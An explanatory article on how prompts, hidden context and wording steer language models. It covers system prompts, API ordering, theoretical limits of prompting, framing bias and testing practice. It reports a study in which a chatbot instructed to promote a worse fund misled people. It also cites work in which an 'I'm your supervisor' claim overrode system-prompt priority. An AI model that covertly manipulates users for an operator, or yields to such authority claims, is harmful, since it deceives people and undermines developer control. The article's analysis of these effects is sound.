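Hidden instructions can strongly affect people's decisions. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

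An instruction can also cause trouble unintentionally. An article from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, quotes a version of Claude's system prompt that told it not to correct a user's terminology. An analyst who writes "profit" but means revenue would probably want to be corrected, even if that may make the conversation less pleasant.

### When the same request builds a different context

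Developers have more control than people who use a text box, because they write much of the context themselves. They usually send it through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. OpenAI's Responses API has one field for instructions and another for input. According to OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2, the API places these top-level instructions after the input for that model and later ones. Changing only the model's name in a request may therefore change the order in which the model reads the text.

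Suppose the instructions are "Reply in English" and the input is a customer's email that ends with "Please reply in German". If the instructions come first, the model reads the request for German last. In the new order for GPT-6.2, it reads the instruction to use English last. The guide doesn't report how this change affects replies, and a model that reliably prioritizes developers' instructions would reply in English in either order. But position affected how well GPT-3.5 Turbo used long contexts, so the order is worth testing.

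OpenAI recommends that developers put lasting instructions in a developer message at the start of the input, because the API can then reuse its earlier processing of an unchanged opening. It suggests keeping the separate instructions field for guidance that applies only to the current request.

The guide also describes a less visible change, in which the API drops the reasoning it had stored from previous turns if a developer edits an earlier part of a conversation. OpenAI warns that this can make answers worse and that the model may use tokens repeating work. A developer who corrects one word in an old message to see if it helps has therefore changed two things, and can't tell from the next reply which one mattered.

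### More prompts than anyone could try

Even a very short prompt is one of an enormous number of possibilities. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{10} = 10^{50}$ strings of ten tokens. A computer that tested a billion per second would need about $3 \times 10^{33}$ years to try them all. Most of these strings are gibberish, but only ten sensible options at each position would still give ten billion prompts.

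In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a prompt of limited length can make a given transformer answer a given set of questions well enough. This is true even when the set contains only one question. A proposed prompt is easy to check by running it, but no known method, even one that avoids trying every prompt, settles every such problem in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof translates logic puzzles into prompting problems, so a fast method for prompts would also solve the puzzles quickly.

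The result concerns the hardest cases, which the researchers built for the purpose. It doesn't mean good prompts are hard to find for ordinary tasks, and people find them every day. Still, it is another reason not to conclude from a failed search for the right prompt that a model lacks an ability.

Short prompts also can't produce every possible reply. There are $10^{50}$ prompts of 10 tokens and $10^{100}$ replies of 20 tokens. If the model always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to one reply, so 10-token prompts can produce at most one in $10^{50}$ of those replies. Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for random sampling. This matters little in practice, since nearly all of the missing replies are gibberish too.

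### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, such as an aircraft on autopilot. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied it to language models. They started with a fixed text, $x_0$, and asked what a model could be made to write next if someone put a prompt, $u$, of at most $k$ tokens in front of it. An output $y$ is reachable if at least one such prompt produces it:

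$$R^k(x_0) = \{\,y : \text{the model continues } u + x_0 \text{ with } y \text{ for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k\,\}.$$

The researchers took passages of Wikipedia text and chose a target for the next token. A program then searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make the target the model's most probable choice. They tested Falcon 7B, Llama 7B and Falcon 40B.

| Target | Share the search reached |
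|---|---|
| The token that really came next | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model thought most likely | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking (Falcon 7B) | 46% |

The first figure isn't very surprising, because the real next token was often likely to begin with. The last figure is more interesting, because some of the tokens that the model had ranked as least likely became the most likely after the program added four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens it could reach, a token's original rank did little to predict how long the prompt had to be. A token's low probability under one prompt is therefore poor evidence of its probability under another.

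These percentages are minimums, since a longer or better search might have reached more targets. The researchers also proved that if the fixed text moves a single attention head's output too far from a target, no prompt of $k$ tokens can make the head produce that target. The distance that counts as too far increases with $k$.

The percentages come from an experiment that was far from ordinary prompting. It controlled one token at a time in models from 2023, and the search didn't require readable prompts. For prompts of four tokens or more, the search also used calculations on the model's internals, which nobody can do through a text box.

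Finding a prompt that produces a correct answer also doesn't show that a model has an ability. The prompt "Always answer 204" might make a model complete "12 × 17 =" correctly, but the model would then give the same answer to "12 × 18 =". To show that the model can multiply, one prompt has to work for many problems without containing the answers.

### Steering with ordinary requests

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) tested how well conversation can control a model's output. The researchers asked three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, to write text at a particular level of formality on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate program scored each reply, and the next message included the score and whether the text was too formal or too informal. The researchers counted a level as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of the opening conversations they tried.

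With feedback alone, none of the models covered the whole range of scores in five turns. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B still couldn't reach most of it. When the initial request included five examples, Gemma and Qwen3 4B covered the range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 3B didn't. The models often overshot the requested score, even though the feedback included both that score and the actual one.

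A level is "out of reach" here if these requests couldn't produce it. Cheng and colleagues had checked that some input could produce the levels they asked for, so the failures show a limit of the conversation and not only of the model. The request was also rather unclear, because it didn't explain what the scoring program meant by a formality of 0.3. Examples could show this, which may be why they helped so much. Gemma did almost perfectly when asked for odd or even numbers, a request whose meaning is obvious.

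A model can also cover the whole range and still be hard to control. For example, a model that wrote at 0.8 when asked for 0.2, and at 0.2 when asked for 0.8, could reach both levels but wouldn't produce the one requested. In a comparison of Qwen models, the larger ones covered more of the range. But even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, while choosing levels at random would miss by about 0.33.

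### A prompt as a program

In theory, a prompt can control a model much more precisely. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting can be Turing-complete, meaning that with the right prompt, a single transformer with fixed weights can compute anything a computer program can.

The proof treats the prompt as a program for a very simple machine, which reads and writes 0s and 1s in a row of cells. Leaving aside how the input gets into the cells, this program changes a 1 to a 0 and a 0 to a 1:

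| Number | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | If the current cell holds 1, go to instruction 3 |
| 1 | Write 1 |
| 2 | Stop |
| 3 | Write 0 |
| 4 | Stop |

If the cell holds 1, the transformer writes down that it jumped ahead three instructions, then that it wrote 0, then that it stopped. At each step, it uses this record to recover the contents of the cells and find the next instruction. The full machine has two rows of cells, and 23 kinds of token are enough to write every program and record.

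The proof depends on the record, which is a form of chain of thought. Transformers that answer immediately can't tell whether strings of arbitrary length contain an odd number of 1s. With the record, a transformer can do a calculation that takes $t$ steps on a standard theoretical computer in at most about $t \log t$ written steps, times a constant.

Qiu and colleagues designed their transformer's weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) lists later proofs that cover limited precision and ordinary attention, under certain assumptions. But as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out, training may not find a solution even if one exists. So the proof by Qiu and colleagues doesn't show that GPT-6 could do anything a computer can do if given the right prompt.

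The proof also doesn't make prompting easy, even for the transformer it describes. Whoever writes the prompt has to know a method for solving the task and spell out every step, as a programmer does. The proof does show that fixed weights alone don't prevent a network from being a general-purpose computer.

Yu and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers accurately with prompts of limited length. They explain that the settings differ because Qiu and colleagues built a special transformer. It is probably at least as important that Qiu and colleagues let the transformer write out its working and then extract the answer, while Yu and colleagues score the answer as the direct continuation of the question.

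Yu and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently long prompt can make the model give the same answer to different questions of the same length. They advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. The theorem doesn't fully support this advice, because the length needed depends on the model and could be far greater than that of any prompt in use. In the codebook study, GPT 5.4 often did much better with pages of definitions, even though its answer was a single label.

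### When meaning is a poor guide

The effect of a prompt can be hard to guess from its meaning, even though people choose prompts by what the words mean. Webson and Pavlick found in 2022 that models could do well even with irrelevant or misleading prompts. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that improve test scores without mentioning the test's subject or how to solve it. These prompts described things like a tone or a character instead. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, in per cent.

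| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | Prompt optimised for each test | Unrelated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama model | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| Allen Institute model | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

The unrelated prompts were clearly best only for the largest model, but it is remarkable that they were competitive at all. The comparison doesn't include the question with no added prompt, so it can't show whether the unrelated text helped or the usual prompts hurt performance. There is some reason to suspect the usual prompts, because the 27-billion-weight model scored between 47% and 83% on school maths problems with the general-purpose prompts, while Zhu and colleagues got 84.5% from a Qwen3.5 model a third of its size on similar problems. The usual prompts may have led to replies that were too long or in the wrong form.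 The unrelated prompts also included a useful instruction to answer the question directly.

Batorski and colleagues found other prompts that made models favour the first option or give even numbers, usually more often than a direct command did. For some of these behaviours, the prompts weren't entirely unrelated, because the researchers had asked for themes that hint at them. The results are still a good reason to test a system prompt that seems to affect only the style of a reply.

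Still, a prompt's meaning often predicts the direction of its effect. Kim and colleagues report that emphasis in a prompt changes both the evidence models select and their verdicts. If a prompt asks for evidence against a claim, it is reasonable to expect more such evidence.

#### Urgency and authority

Phrases such as "This is urgent" don't change the task, but they give the model information about the situation. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, measured the effect of such phrases by giving five open-weight models pairs of contradictory instructions. For example, one instruction was to write a paragraph arguing that remote work improves productivity, and the other was to argue the opposite. Without any added phrase, the models usually tried to follow both.

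The researchers then put one of 400 short phrases in front of the second instruction. Some claimed authority, and others appealed to urgency, guilt or a friendly relationship. The phrases made models more likely to follow only the second instruction, and the extra length or the position could not fully explain the effect. The same kinds of phrase tended to work best on all five models.

This response is sensible in some ways, since most people would start with the urgent request if a colleague made two incompatible ones and called one urgent. The experiment doesn't show that urgency improves answers when there is no conflict, and threats and offers of money didn't help in the Wharton tests. The danger is greater when the phrase comes from somewhere unexpected. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a claim such as "I'm your supervisor" could override the distinction between a system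 prompt and a user's message.

Position also mattered in a preliminary test, where the effects of different phrases varied about nine times as much before the second instruction as before the first. A developer who moves an instruction may therefore change how strongly the surrounding words affect the model.

#### The same number described two ways

Language models can judge the same facts differently depending on how they are worded. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) tested nine OpenAI models on ten investment scenarios, with 900 prompts per model. Each scenario presented the same financial information in a positive or a negative way. In one, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores*, a firm had either kept 77% of its clients or lost 23%. The wording had the strongest and most consistent effects on judgments of client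 retention and drawdowns (falls in an investment's value from its peak).

Prompts that explained this bias did little to reduce it. Presenting both versions worked best. For example, an analyst could write that 77% of clients stayed and 23% left. A separate model that detected and rewrote one-sided prompts also helped in most cases, and would be quicker for a firm with thousands of prompts. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the study didn't include models from other companies.

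Asking a model about its beliefs may not reveal that a prompt has influenced its choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky investment. Positive images made them choose the risky one 16.8 percentage points more often, but their estimates of the chance that it was good barely changed and stayed close to the correct values.

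### How people adapt

People can learn to steer a model without understanding any of this, at least when they can see how well they are doing. MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models* describes an experiment by Eaman Jahani, David Holtz and colleagues with nearly 1,900 people. Each person had 25 minutes to recreate a picture, using at least ten prompts and a randomly assigned OpenAI image generator: DALL-E 2, the more advanced DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts.

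People using plain DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, and wrote prompts 24% longer. The researchers attribute about half of the improvement to the better model and half to the changed prompts. To separate the two effects, one can run the old prompts on the new model. Suppose old prompts score 50 on the old model and 60 on the new one, while new prompts score 70 on the new one. The model then accounts for ten points of the gain and the prompts for the other ten.

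When GPT-4 secretly rewrote people's prompts, the results were worse than with plain DALL-E 3. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, and people learning to control the system had no way of knowing why the picture didn't match their words.

Holtz says the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers. People who started out with worse results gained the most. But the task made learning unusually easy, because everyone could compare each picture with the target. Someone who asks a chatbot about a returns policy can't compare its reply with the right answer. Jahani also cautions that the pattern may not hold for open-ended tasks with no single right answer.

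### Do newer models make this unnecessary?

Prompting may matter less as models get better at working out what people want, and some evidence supports this. Larger models were easier to control in Cheng and colleagues' tests, and Anthropic found that its newer models could do without most of Claude Code's old system prompt. Someone who writes a clear request in ordinary language probably needs fewer tricks now than in 2022.

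But a model that interprets the request correctly can still be wrong about the situation. The shop's chatbot might infer that "it" is the tent and that the customer wants a refund, then apply last year's policy because that was the only one in its context. Products now put more into the context, including memories, tools and search results. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 can be more sensitive to stray instructions, which suggests that better instruction-following may make some hidden text more important.

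### Keeping control

A developer can keep control of a prompt by treating it like other software and saving everything the model receives, including the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the tool descriptions and the order in which they appear. The developer should also record the exact model version and effort setting. Replies will still vary at random, so important tests need several runs.

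The next requirement is a set of test questions with known answers. Yu and colleagues calculated how many it takes to ensure that a score on the test is close to the score on all such questions. If $L$ is the length of the prompt in tokens, $T$ the size of the vocabulary, $\epsilon$ the largest acceptable gap and $\delta$ the acceptable risk of exceeding it, then it is enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{\left(\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

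For a ten-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000, a gap of 10 percentage points and a 5% risk, this gives about 100,000 questions. More questions are needed when there are more prompts to choose from, and this guarantee covers every possible ten-token prompt, including whichever one happens to suit the test questions best. By a standard formula, a developer who writes ten prompts in advance and compares only those needs about 300 questions for the same guarantee.

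After that, the developer should change one thing at a time, especially when switching models. Suppose the shop's developer moves to GPT-6.2 and tests the chatbot on 400 questions, with these invented results:

| Setup | Correct |
|---|---|
| Old model, old prompt | 88% |
| GPT-6.2, same code | 79% |
| GPT-6.2, instructions moved back to the start | 87% |
| GPT-6.2, instructions at the start and reworded | 92% |

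Someone who stopped after the second test would blame the model for a loss that came mostly from the new order. If they ran only the first and last tests, they would credit the model with an improvement that came from the rewording. A change in effort can also distort the comparison. OpenAI tells developers who used the "none" setting to use "low" with GPT-6.2, so a fair comparison would also run the old model at "low" if it has that setting.

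The developer should rerun the tests whenever the model changes, because some prompts stop working on newer models. The CFA Institute also recommends retesting when tools and data change. The shop's developer should therefore also retest the day the shop publishes a new returns policy.

A customer can't do most of this, but can leave less for the hidden parts to decide. Starting a new conversation removes earlier messages, and some products let users turn memory off. The customer could also write:

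> I bought a tent from your website on 12 October. What is the last day I can return it for a refund? Quote the sentence in your returns policy that says so, and give the policy's date.

If the quoted policy is from last year, the customer knows that the problem isn't the wording of the question.
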